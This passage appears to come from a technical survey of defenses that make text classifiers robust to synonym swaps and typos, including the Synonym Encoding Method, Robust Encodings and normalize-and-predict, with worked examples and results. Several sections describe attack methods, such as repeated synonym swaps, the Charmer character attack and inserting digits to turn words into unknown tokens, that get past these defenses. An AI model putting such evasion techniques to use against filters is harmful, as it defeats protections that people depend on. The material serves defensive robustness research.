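The 2019 algorithm did not specify the order in which to visit words. Wang and colleagues illustrated the consequences with a group of synonyms spread from left to right in the vector space. The group ends up with two codes if the algorithm visits the words on the left first, then those on the right, then those in the middle, but with only one code if it goes straight across in either direction.

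In a revised draft, they argued that this hardly matters. Replacing a single word with a synonym usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so giving the two words different codes should rarely do harm. They added that the randomness might even make the classifier harder to attack. The first point is true of a typical swap, but an attacker looks for the exceptions and can combine many swaps. Randomness offers little protection once the table is fixed, because an attacker can find useful swaps by submitting texts and comparing the predictions.

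The result is sensitive to word frequencies, as the hotel-review example shows. If "fine" occurred 200 times and "decent" 150, instead of the reverse, "fine" would come third. Its synonym "nice" already has the code "good", so "fine" would get that code too, and so would "decent". "Adequate" would then get the same code through "decent", and all five words would share one cluster. A slightly different collection of training reviews could close the gap entirely, but also make "good" and "adequate" indistinguishable to the classifier.

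Of the 120 possible orders for the five words, 64 produce a single cluster and 56 produce two clusters with one uncovered swap between them. Orders that start with "fine", in the middle of the chain, always give a single cluster. Orders that start at either end do so only a third of the time, because the next word without a code must be the one adjacent to the growing cluster.

The published 2021 version sorts the entire dictionary by frequency. Wang and colleagues also varied how many words were in frequency order and measured the effect on four networks under attack on IMDB.

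Sorting by frequency determines which word represents each cluster, though, as the example shows, it does not guarantee that the clusters cover more swaps. When the representative is a frequent word, the encoder changes less of the text. In the example, it changes 600 of the 1,800 occurrences. If "nice" represented the first cluster instead of "good", the encoder would change 1,000 occurrences there instead of 400. Frequent words also tend to have better word vectors because they appeared in more contexts in the training text, which matters for a classifier that starts from pre-trained vectors.

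### How far the synonym lists should reach

Wang and colleagues varied $\delta$ from 0 to 1.2 and $k$ from 5 to 15, using the three smaller networks on IMDB. At $\delta = 0$ every list is empty and every word is its own representative, so the encoder changes nothing and accuracy under attack is lowest. As $\delta$ grew, accuracy under attack rose quickly, peaked at $\delta = 0.5$ and then declined slowly. The method already helped at $k = 5$, but some synonyms still had different codes. Accuracy under attack was highest at $k = 10$, then fell slightly and leveled off. Clean accuracy fell slightly as either $\delta$ or $k$ increased.

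The rise occurs because longer lists put more of the attacker's swaps inside clusters. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to merging words that are not synonyms. A common word can have odd neighbors. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) takes 30 candidates for "on" from counter-fitted vectors, and they include "circa", "dated", "days" and the Spanish "sobre". Merging such words discards information that the classifier could use, and accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same texts.

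Some of the swaps in the attacked reviews of 2019 are not between synonyms. A "warm" experience became "tepid", the "worst" film became the "hardest", and the best "director" became the best "superintendent". A group of 35 volunteers still labeled between 88 and 89.3 percent of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 93.7 percent of the unaltered ones. But an encoder that covers the swap from "worst" to "hardest" must treat the two as one word, even though "worst" is much stronger evidence of a reviewer's opinion.

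Since clean accuracy fell only slightly, lost information may not account for the whole decline. Another possible cause is that longer lists can separate close synonyms that shorter lists kept together. For example, suppose four words lie on a line at positions 0, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.0, and the outer two are the most frequent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the two inner words are each other's only synonyms, so they share a cluster. With $\delta = 1.0$, the word at 0.9 gets its code from the word at 0, but the word at 1.1 is too far from 0 and gets its code from the word at 2.0. The two inner words are now in different clusters, though they are only 0.2 apart. An attacker limited to swaps within a distance of 0.5 cannot change the encoding with the shorter lists but can with the longer ones. It is unclear whether this happens often enough in a real vocabulary to explain the measured decline.

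The leveling off at high $k$ occurs because each word's list ends after $k$ words or at distance $\delta$, whichever comes first. With $\delta$ held at 0.5, a word with only seven neighbors within that distance gets the same list for $k = 10$ as for $k = 15$. Once most words have fewer than $k$ neighbors within $\delta$, raising $k$ further makes almost no difference.

The best value of $\delta$ may also depend on the attacker. Robustness tests commonly take substitutes from within a distance of 0.5, as Bouri and Saoud do, so an encoder facing them has little to gain from grouping words that are farther apart. The peak at 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mark where words stop being synonyms. The best value could be higher against an attacker that takes substitutes from farther away.

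### Training the classifier and running it

Once the table is complete, the designer encodes the training texts and trains the network on them, with the original labels and no additional data. In the example, "nice" never appears in the encoded texts, and "good" appears 1,400 times instead of 1,000.

Encoding a new text takes one lookup per word, which takes negligible time compared with running the network. The table needs to be built only once, and the slow part is finding each word's nearest neighbors. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, which a modern computer can compare in minutes. Wang and colleagues found that training with SEM was faster than ordinary training because the encoded texts contain fewer distinct words.

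SEM is also easy to add to existing networks. The table depends only on the word vectors, the word counts and the settings $\delta$ and $k$, so several networks can use the same table. If a designer changes either setting, however, each network needs retraining because the new table encodes texts differently.

### Changes between 2019 and 2021

The published 2021 version sorts the dictionary and makes one other small change to the algorithm. A word without a code now takes the code of the closest coded word in its own synonym list, whereas in the 2019 version it took the code of the closest coded word in the whole dictionary. Both rules give the same result, because the 2019 rule applied only if the synonym list contained a coded word, and any closer coded word would also be in the list.

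The experiments changed more. The published version adds BERT and a rival defense, interval bound propagation. It keeps the IMDB and Yahoo! Answers results for the three smaller networks but replaces those for AG's News. The 2019 table had given the word-CNN and the Bi-LSTM the same 15 numbers on that dataset, probably through a copying error. The figure for the word-CNN with SEM under the greedy attack rose from 63.9 percent in the 2019 version to 80.0 percent in the 2021 version.

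The 2021 results also omit an attack that Wang and colleagues designed in 2019, an improved genetic algorithm that can replace the word at one position several times. It can change "good" to "nice" and then to "fine", for example, and so reach other clusters even when it starts from a representative. On IMDB this attack reduced accuracy with SEM to 65.1 percent for the word-CNN, 71.2 for the LSTM and 69.3 for the Bi-LSTM, lower in each case than under any of the three attacks in the published version. The differences are between one and about two points, which is too small on 200 texts to show that repeated swaps were the reason. The attack was also stronger than the older genetic one against undefended networks.

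## Robust Encodings: balancing cluster size against the number of reachable encodings

The Synonym Encoding Method sets the borders between clusters as it goes through the dictionary, without accounting for which swaps they leave uncovered. In their Robust Encodings (RobEn) framework, Jones and colleagues instead score a set of clusters with a formula that has one adjustable weight, then search for clusters with a high score. They tested RobEn only on typing errors, but they say it extends easily to synonyms.

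The formula combines stability and fidelity. An encoder has high stability if attackers can reach only a few encodings of each text, and high fidelity if the encoded texts still contain the information a classifier needs. These goals conflict because merging words improves stability but discards information.

Jones and colleagues wanted one encoder that could serve many tasks, which makes fidelity hard to define because different tasks need different information. In their example, merging the numbers 2 and 6 is harmless for telling odd from even but harmful for finding the remainder after division by 3. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the framework's co-authors, gives an example closer to synonyms. Most tasks can treat paraphrases alike, but identifying a text's author depends on differences in wording. The formula therefore penalizes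 every merger by an amount that depends only on how common the words are.

### Scoring stability and fidelity

For a word $w$, let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of representatives that an attacker can produce by replacing $w$:

$$B_\pi(w) = \{\pi(\tilde{w}) : \tilde{w} \in B(w)\}.$$

In the hotel-review example, the clusters are {good, nice} and {decent, fine, adequate}. An attacker can replace "good" only with "nice", which has the same representative, so $B_\pi(\text{good})$ contains only "good". "Nice" can also become "fine", whose representative is "decent", so $B_\pi(\text{nice})$ contains both "good" and "decent".

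Write $\rho(w)$ for the relative frequency of $w$ in a large collection of text. The stability of a set of clusters $C$ is minus the average number of reachable representatives per word:

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|.$$

The best possible value is −1, at which no swap changes the encoding. Small differences matter because the options multiply across a text. If a text consisted of $L$ words drawn independently with frequencies $\rho$, its expected number of reachable encodings would be $(-\mathrm{Stab})^L$. For 20 words, a stability of −1.31 gives about 200 encodings on average, and a stability of −2.42 gives about 46 million. Words in real texts are not independent, so these figures are rough estimates.

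To measure fidelity, Jones and colleagues give each word a vector $v_w$ that has a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. The vector $\mu_c$ of a cluster $c$ is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is minus the average squared distance between a word and its cluster:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2.$$

The weighting reflects what happens in training. If a common word and a rare word share a symbol, the classifier learns to treat the symbol mostly like the common word. It then loses little accuracy on texts with the common word, and the errors occur on the few texts with the rare one.

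With these vectors, the formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose someone sees only the representative and guesses the original word by drawing a member of the cluster at random, in proportion to frequency. The chance of a wrong guess, averaged over all words, is exactly $-\mathrm{Fid}$. For a cluster of two words that occur $a$ and $b$ times, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

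Merging "good" (1,000 occurrences) with "nice" (400) causes 571 wrong guesses, while merging it with a word that occurs ten times causes about 20. The number of wrong guesses is never more than twice the frequency of the rarer word, so the formula favors attaching rare words to common ones and keeping common words apart.

The final score is a weighted average of the two, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses:

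$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

Jones and colleagues want the clusters that maximize $\Phi$, since both of its terms carry a minus sign, although they write in places that they minimize it.

### The trade-off on five words

The table gives scores for three ways of clustering the hotel words, using the frequencies from the previous section: 1,000 for "good", 400 for "nice", 200 for "decent", 150 for "fine" and 50 for "adequate". The last column shows which values of $\gamma$ make each option the best of the three.

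| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Best of the three for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | −1 | −0.62 | $\gamma$ below about 0.64 |
| {good, nice} and {decent, fine, adequate} | −1.31 | −0.45 | $\gamma$ from about 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Five separate words | −2.42 | 0 | $\gamma$ above about 0.71 |

In the second row, "nice" and "fine" each have two reachable representatives, and every other word has one. These two words make up 550 of the 1,800 occurrences, so the average per occurrence is $1 + 550/1800 \approx 1.31$.

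The Synonym Encoding Method produces the two clusters in the second row. They beat the other rows only in a narrow range of $\gamma$, and no value of $\gamma$ makes them the best choice overall. Moving the border one step along the chain gives {good, nice, fine} and {decent, adequate}, with a stability of −1.19 and a fidelity of −0.48. These clusters score higher than the second row whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.77, and the five separate words score higher than the second row whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.71.

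The new border is better because it leaves fewer word occurrences with a second reachable representative. A border gives one to each of the two neighbors in the chain that it separates. The new border separates "fine" and "decent", which occur 350 times in total, while the old one separated "nice" and "fine", which occur 550 times. Fidelity is slightly lower because "fine" now shares a cluster with more common words, but the gain in stability outweighs this.

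### Merging clusters step by step

At $\gamma = 0$ only stability counts, so every word must have a single reachable representative. This requires merging each connected component into one cluster. Jones and colleagues call the result connected component encodings. Only fidelity counts at $\gamma = 1$, and every word stays in its own cluster.

For values in between, there are far too many possible clusterings to check them all, so Jones and colleagues use agglomerative clustering, which starts with every word in its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much $\Phi$ would change if it merged any two clusters connected by at least one edge of the graph, and it makes the merger with the largest gain. It stops when no merger would raise $\Phi$.

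For the hotel words and $\gamma = 0.65$, the algorithm makes three mergers:

| Round | Best available merger | Change in $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "good" with "nice" | +0.066 |
| 2 | {good, nice} with "fine" | +0.029 |
| 3 | "decent" with "adequate" | +0.020 |
| 4 | {good, nice, fine} with {decent, adequate} | −0.023, so the algorithm stops |

The result is the pair of clusters with the better border. In this small example, it also has the highest score of all 52 possible clusterings, but a greedy procedure like this can miss the best clustering because it never undoes a merge.

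The Synonym Encoding Method uses only the order of the word frequencies, whereas the score $\Phi$ uses their values. A small change in the frequencies changes the score of any given clustering only slightly, but it can still make the greedy search choose different clusters when two mergers have nearly equal gains.

Agglomerative clustering is slower than a single pass through the dictionary, but it needs to run only once for all tasks. For $N$ words and $E$ edges, Jones and colleagues give a running time of $O(N^2E)$, because there are up to $N$ rounds, each round evaluates up to $E$ mergers, and each evaluation takes up to $N$ steps.

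### Computing robust accuracy exactly

With few reachable encodings per text, one can calculate robust accuracy exactly by running the classifier $g$ on each of them, as explained earlier. For a text of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the number of runs is

$$|B_\pi(x_1)| \times |B_\pi(x_2)| \times \dots \times |B_\pi(x_L)|.$$

For "Nice room, fine view", the earlier example, this gives $2 \times 2 = 4$.

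If a text has more than 10,000 encodings, Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds. This happened for 0.009 percent of their test texts, so the assumption can lower the reported robust accuracy by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The same method works for attackers who may change only a few words, except that $g$ is run only on the encodings they can reach within that limit. In the typo experiments, average accuracy fell from 76.1 percent with no changes to 71.3 percent with four changed words per text. Allowing more changes, up to a typo in every word, did not lower it further.

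### From typos to clusters

In the main experiments, the attacker may make one typo in every word: insert a lowercase letter, delete a letter, replace a letter, or swap two adjacent letters. The first and last letters must stay the same, which Jones and colleagues base on psychological studies of how people read scrambled words. Even under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, and the average film review in the tests has about $10^{97}$.

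A typo usually produces a string that is not a word, so the graph differs from a synonym graph. Its points are the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English that also have GloVe vectors. An edge connects two words if both can become the same typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". The encoder cannot determine which word the writer meant, so the two words need a shared representative if each is to have only one reachable encoding.

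The encoder also needs an encoding for typos such as "aut". Jones and colleagues give each one the representative of the most frequent word it could have come from. Common words then keep a single encoding more often, and most of the instability is in rarer words. In their example with "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt", a balanced set of clusters separates "at" from "about", and only the uncommon word "abet" has typos with several encodings. If a string could not have come from any word in the vocabulary, the encoder replaces it with the symbol that marks hidden words in BERT's training.

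A typo corrector, by contrast, uses the surrounding words to try to recover the intended word, so one typo can change how it corrects other words. This makes it infeasible to list all its possible outputs and compute robust accuracy exactly. RobEn's encoder may well replace "aunt" with "at", but it does so every time, and $g$ was trained on texts with the same replacement. Jia notes that $g$ can also use context to infer the original word.

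Jia applies the same reasoning to changes in sentence structure. A notation called Abstract Meaning Representation represents "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and several rearrangements of it in the same way. Programs that convert sentences to this notation make mistakes, but a defense would still work if they made the same mistake on every version of a sentence.

### Results on six tasks

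Jones and colleagues tested the two kinds of clusters on six GLUE tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MRPC and QQP, it decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each kind of clustering used a single encoder for all six tasks, and only BERT, which served as $g$, had to be trained separately for each task.

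The comparison systems were ordinary BERT, BERT trained with four randomly misspelled copies of each text, and BERT with its input first run through a typo corrector by Pruthi and colleagues (2019). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

| System | Clean | Under a heuristic attack | Exact robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT with misspelled copies | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
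| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| RobEn, connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The heuristic attack changes one word at a time, keeps the five most promising versions, and tries only a few typos per word. It can miss typos that would fool the model, so the typo corrector's 35.3 percent is an upper limit on its robust accuracy. RobEn's advantage in robust accuracy is therefore at least 36 points, and probably more. For the agglomerative clusters, whose robust accuracy is known, the heuristic attack overestimated it by 2.1 points.

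The agglomerative clusters lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points compared with ordinary BERT, with losses ranging from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. On RTE, exact robust accuracy was only 49.8 percent, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers.

Compared with connected components, the agglomerative clusters raised average clean accuracy by 3.4 points but robust accuracy by only 1.3. $g$ was more accurate because it could distinguish more words, but attackers could exploit some of those distinctions. On QQP, the benefit to attackers was larger, and robust accuracy fell from 82.2 to 81.4 percent.

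Most texts had few reachable encodings. With agglomerative clusters, 66 percent of SST-2 inputs and 25 percent of RTE inputs had only one, and most inputs on both tasks had fewer than nine. With connected components, 87 percent of SST-2 inputs and 40 percent of RTE inputs had only one.

Connected components leave no border for an attacker to cross, but they fall short of 100 percent because of words outside the vocabulary, such as rare names. Jia explains that a typo in an unknown word can produce a string that is also a typo of a known word, which changes the encoder's output. The effect on accuracy was small. On SST-2, connected components had a clean accuracy of 80.6 percent and a robust accuracy of 80.1 percent.

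Jones and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on SST-2, from 0 to roughly 0.6. As $\gamma$ increased, clean accuracy rose, and so did the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first, because the improvement in the classifier outweighed the extra opportunities for attack, and then fell. It was highest on the development data at $\gamma = 0.3$, which they then used for every task. They did not tune $\gamma$ separately for the other five tasks, so a different value might have worked better there, for example on QQP.

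### Scrambled letters, where the trade-off disappears

Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who may rearrange the inner letters of each word, for example changing "perturbation" to "peabrruottin". All scrambled versions of a word have the same first letter, last letter and alphabetized inner letters, which can serve as the cluster's label. Two words share a cluster only if they are scrambled versions of each other.

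Unlike similarity between synonyms, this relation is transitive, so the attacker can directly swap any two words that a chain connects, and the clusters stay small. The rule also applies to unknown words, so each text has only one reachable encoding.

Average clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4 percent, 4.8 points below ordinary BERT's clean accuracy; on SST-2 the loss was 0.6 points. Without the defense, a heuristic search for harmful scramblings reduced BERT's average accuracy from 86.2 to 15.7 percent. Complete invariance lowers accuracy only slightly when the attacker's changes divide the vocabulary into small groups with no links between them.

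### Attacks outside the typo rules

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the agglomerative clusters against a stronger attack called Charmer. At each step, Charmer finds the positions where a change affects the prediction most, tries every available character there, and keeps the most damaging result. The classifier, a BERT model trained on encoded SST-2 texts, had a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent.

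When Charmer had to follow typo rules like those of the original experiments, it flipped only 0.96 percent of correct predictions. Without the rules it flipped all of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then removed one rule at a time while keeping the others:

| Rule removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96% |
| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 0.96% |
| Change each word only once | 5.46% |
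| Keep the last character | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 98.09% |

The encoder's treatment of unknown strings explains much of this. If an attacker writes "mov1e", the encoder replaces it with the symbol for unknown words, because the string is not a permitted typo of any word. An attacker who can insert a digit can therefore delete any word from the encoded text. Changing a word's first or last letter often has the same effect, or turns the word into a typo of a different one.

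Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defenses of this kind give a false sense of robustness. The exact robust accuracies are still correct for the typos they cover, but someone trying to get past a spam filter has no reason to follow the rules about first letters and digits. Other methods can drop these rules by accepting other limits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in a text, but only one or two in total. On AG's News it certified 38.8 percent of texts against one change and 13.9 percent against two.

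### What carries over to synonyms

The definitions of stability and fidelity, the merging algorithm and the exact check all work for synonyms because they need only a substitution set for each word, as the hotel example shows. The graph becomes simpler because an edge connects two words that an attacker can swap directly, rather than two words that share a misspelling.

Unknown strings also stop being a problem. An attacker who takes synonyms from a fixed list can only substitute words on that list, and the designer can put the whole list in the vocabulary. A word not on the list has no substitutes, so it has only one encoding. Connected components would then make clean and robust accuracy exactly equal, without the small gap found in the typo experiments.

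However, synonyms lack two features that helped against typos. One is the freedom to choose which cluster a misspelling joins. "Aet" is not a word, so assigning it to the cluster of "at" keeps that common word stable without merging any real words. A synonym is a real word that already has its own cluster assignment. If all five hotel words are in separate clusters, even "good" has two reachable encodings, and the only way to reduce them to one is to merge "good" with "nice".

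The other is the rule about first and last letters. It keeps "good" and "bad" in different connected components, because no chain of permitted typos can change a word's first letter from "g" to "b". With 676 combinations of first and last letter, the typo graph cannot collapse into one giant component. This probably helps explain why the connected components still reached 72.7 percent clean accuracy, which Jones and colleagues found surprisingly high. Synonym chains have no such barrier, as the 19,122-word component described earlier shows, so $\gamma = 0$ is not a realistic choice for synonyms.

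The typo setting of $\gamma = 0.3$ might not work either, since it would put all five hotel words in one cluster. A designer would have to choose $\gamma$ again and probably change the fidelity measure too. The simple vectors treat all pairs of different words as equally far apart, so merging "good" with "nice" lowers fidelity exactly as much as merging "good" with an equally common antonym. This is reasonable for typos, because words that share a misspelling usually have unrelated meanings, but it ignores similarity in meaning, which is the most useful information for clustering synonyms.

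Jones and colleagues mention that $v_w$ could be an ordinary word vector, and decided against it to avoid extra assumptions. With such vectors, merging two words that occur $a$ and $b$ times costs

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert^2.$$

For the simple vectors, the squared distance is always 2, which gives the earlier formula. For counter-fitted vectors no more than 0.5 apart, it is at most 0.25, so the penalty for merging close synonyms would be at most an eighth as large. The penalty for merging "good" with "bad" would be larger than for merging it with an equally common close synonym, because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. Optimizing the score would then tend to break long chains where the meaning has drifted. This seems a natural way to adapt the framework, but it would suit tasks such as classifying film reviews better than identifying authors.

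Long texts are another obstacle. SST-2 inputs are single sentences, while IMDB reviews often have hundreds of words. If each unstable word has two reachable representatives, a text can contain at most 13 of them without exceeding the cap of 10,000 encodings. In a review of 250 words, that is about one word in 20. In *Building Adversarially Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, a talk on both approaches, Jia named good scaling to large inputs as a strength of certificates, and the ability to use any network and serve many tasks as the strength of robust encodings. For long reviews, a designer would have to lower $\gamma$ and merge more words, or accept that the exact check fails for many texts.

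No published synonym encoder appears to optimize these measures of stability and fidelity. The 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* discusses RobEn only as a way of handling misspelled words. The closest counterpart for synonyms is still the Synonym Encoding Method. In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues also combine synonym swaps with clustering, but they cluster altered versions of a text by meaning, and their guarantee comes from randomized smoothing.

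## What merging words costs in accuracy

The fidelity measure in Robust Encodings depends only on word frequencies, but how much a merger lowers accuracy on a particular task also depends on the labels. Merging two common words lowers accuracy a lot if they reliably indicate different labels, but not if they indicate the same one.

### The best accuracy left after merging

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues calculate the cost in their analysis of "normalize-and-predict", the general framework behind their program normalizer. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of cases in which the input is $x$, and let $C$ be a group of inputs with the same encoding. A classifier that sees only the encoding must give the whole group one label, so it does best to choose the label that is right most often. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

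$$\sum_{C}\ \max_{l}\ \sum_{x\in C}\mu(x)\,\Pr(y=l\mid x).$$

(The paper prints $y \neq l$ in the last factor, apparently by mistake, since the result only makes sense with $y = l$.)

Suppose each film review contains either "funny" or "silly", and a classifier uses only that word to predict whether the review is positive or negative. "Funny" appears in 60 percent of reviews, and 90 percent of those are positive. "Silly" appears in the other 40 percent, and 40 percent of those are positive. A classifier that distinguishes the words labels "funny" reviews positive and "silly" reviews negative, and is right for $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 78$ percent of reviews. If the encoder merges the words, the classifier must give every review the same label. The best choice is positive, which is right for $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 70$ percent.

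If 60 percent of the "silly" reviews were positive instead, merging the two words would not reduce accuracy. With or without the merger, the classifier would label both words positive and be 78 percent accurate.

With two labels, this cost has a simple form. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of positive cases for two words that occur with frequencies $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If the words favor different labels, merging them costs

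$$\min\big(\mu_1\,|2p_1-1|,\ \mu_2\,|2p_2-1|\big).$$

This is 0.48 for "funny" and 0.08 for "silly", so merging them lowers accuracy by 8 points. A merger reduces accuracy only slightly if either word is rare or is only weakly predictive of the label.

The fidelity penalty for this merger is 0.48 whether or not the two words favor the same label. For one-word texts, the penalty is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by merging. A classifier can always give both words the more common word's best label, which loses at most the rarer word's share of cases, and the penalty is never smaller than that share.

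The average also doesn't show which reviews lose accuracy. In the example, accuracy stays at 90 percent on "funny" reviews but falls from 60 to 40 percent on "silly" reviews. The classifier would get most "silly" reviews wrong, even though its overall accuracy fell by only 8 points.

Requiring the encoder to cover another swap never raises the limit on accuracy. The limit stays the same if the swap joins two groups with the same best label. It falls if their best labels differ, because the combined group can keep at most one of them, which lowers accuracy in at least one of the original groups.

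The formula explains the loss of accuracy, but we can rarely use it to calculate that loss for real texts. Here $x$ is a whole text, and almost every review in a collection occurs only once, so we can't estimate how often that exact wording would be positive. The formula also assumes a perfect classifier. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the analysis, separates the unavoidable loss from merging words from losses due to small samples, weak models or poor training.

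Merging can reduce the avoidable losses. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues construct a task with five yes-or-no features, two of which are interchangeable. A linear classifier, which adds up a fixed score for each feature present, cannot solve this task on the original inputs. It would have to score one of the interchangeable features higher than another feature in some inputs, but lower in inputs where its partner is also present. After the pair is merged, a linear classifier can label every input correctly. A real classifier trained on merged words may therefore lose less accuracy than the formula suggests, or even gain some.

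### Why ideal adversarial training does no better

A classifier with lower clean accuracy might still have the highest possible accuracy under attack. To test this, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues compare their framework with an ideal form of adversarial training. It finds the most damaging variant of every input and chooses among all possible classifiers, so by definition it achieves the highest possible robust accuracy.

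By the theorem mentioned earlier, normalization matches this ideal if the attacker can undo and chain changes freely. The proof starts with the ideal classifier $f^*$ and turns it into one that gives a single label to each connected component:

1. For each component, list the labels that $f^*$ gives to its members.
2. Choose the label on that list that is right most often in the component, and give it to every member. Call the new classifier $f$.
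3. Suppose $f$ fails on some input $x$ with true label $y$. Then the attacker can reach an input $z$ that $f$ labels as something other than $y$.
4. Because of how $f$ was built, $f^*$ gives that same wrong label to some input $z'$ in the same component as $z$.
5. The attacker can get from $z$ to $z'$, since all changes are reversible and chains are allowed. So $f^*$ also fails on $x$.

Therefore, $f$ withstands the attacker on every input where $f^*$ does. $f$ can run on normalized inputs because it treats all members of a component the same.

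Even with the theorem, merging can still lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. In an example from malware detection, a program can call either of two functions that do the same job, one open-source and the other protected by authentication. Malware writers mostly use the open-source one because it is more convenient, so in ordinary data the choice of function is good evidence of whether a program is malware. That evidence is no longer useful if an attacker gets past the authentication and uses the protected function. Merging the two functions lowers accuracy on ordinary data, but the classifier would have lost that accuracy under attack anyway.

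The 2022 version also handles changes that work in only one direction. It merges two inputs only if the attacker can get from each to the other, and it proves that such mergers never lower the best achievable robust accuracy. It uses adversarial training for one-way changes. Applied to synonyms, this method would keep a rare word separate from "good" if the attacker could swap the rare word for "good" but no chain of swaps led back. The encoder would then lose less information, but the classifier would no longer be fully invariant to swaps.

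### Single swaps on the five-word chain

Step 5 of the proof fails if the attacker can swap each word only once, as in Jia and colleagues' tests. The attacker may be able to reach $z$ from $x$ but have no swap left to reach $z'$.

Suppose again that one word decides each text in the hotel-review chain, that "good" and "nice" always mean a positive review, and that "fine", "decent" and "adequate" always mean a negative one. Only neighboring words in this list can replace each other. The table compares three encoders, each with the best label for every cluster. The middle columns use the earlier frequencies, in which "nice" occurs 400 times and "fine" 150 times. The last two columns reduce these counts to 40 and 15 and leave the other frequencies unchanged.

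| Clusters | Clean | Robust | Clean, rare border words | Robust, rare border words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 77.8% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| {good, nice} and {fine, decent, adequate} | 100% | 69.4% | 100% | 95.8% |
| {good, nice, fine} and {decent, adequate} | 91.7% | 80.6% | 98.9% | 83.5% |

With a single cluster, the classifier labels every review positive, so it is right about "good" and "nice" whatever words the attacker swaps. The encoder in the second row separates the words where the labels change, so it makes no mistakes on unaltered text. The attacker can flip its predictions only for "nice" and "fine", but these make up 550 of the 1,800 occurrences.

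When the two border words are rare, only 55 of 1,305 occurrences are vulnerable, and splitting the chain gives robust accuracy 16 points higher than full invariance does. Merging everything would protect those few texts but would misclassify all the negative reviews.

Even with the original frequencies, the third encoder has higher robust accuracy than a fully invariant one. It misclassifies every "fine" review and leaves "decent" open to attack, but it is safe on "good", "nice" and "adequate", which make up 80.6 percent of occurrences. No labeling of the five words has higher robust accuracy at these frequencies.

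If the attacker could repeat swaps, both two-cluster encoders would have zero robust accuracy, because a chain of swaps can turn any word into one with the other label. The single cluster would then be best at 77.8 percent, as the theorem implies. The best amount of merging therefore depends on how many swaps in a row the attacker can make before the meaning changes too much.

### Identifying programmers, and detecting malware

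Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in identifying a program's author, a task where normalization removes some of the habits that distinguish programmers. Their data were 1,632 C++ files in which 204 programmers solved the same eight problems from Google's Code Jam contest. The researchers trained the classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had been the test.

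The attack tries sequences of rewrites and explores the most promising ones further. The table shows the percent accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and an LSTM, both from the 2022 version. The attacker could see each classifier's scores, including those for normalized programs.

| Classifier | No attack | The 35 rewrites that the normalizer handles | All 42 rewrites |
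|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, undefended | 90.4 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| Random forest, normalized | 76.1 | 70.5 | 37.3 |
| LSTM, undefended | 88.4 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 76.7 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| LSTM, normalized | 78.7 | 71.2 | 49.9 |

Normalization lowered the random forest's clean accuracy by 14.3 points and the LSTM's by 9.7. These are large losses, but adversarial training lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy by 11.7 points. The difference between the two defenses is too small to mean much, since their clean accuracies have error margins of about 4 to 5 points, but normalization was far more accurate under attack.

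In theory, the two defenses should be equally good against reversible rewrites. The gap arises because adversarial training in practice is far from ideal. Finding the most damaging sequence of rewrites is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size. To finish training within a month, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues used a weaker search that looked 5 rewrites ahead instead of 25 and tried 10 random continuations instead of 50. The resulting LSTM was about 60 percent accurate against the weaker search, but only 30.8 percent accurate against the full one.

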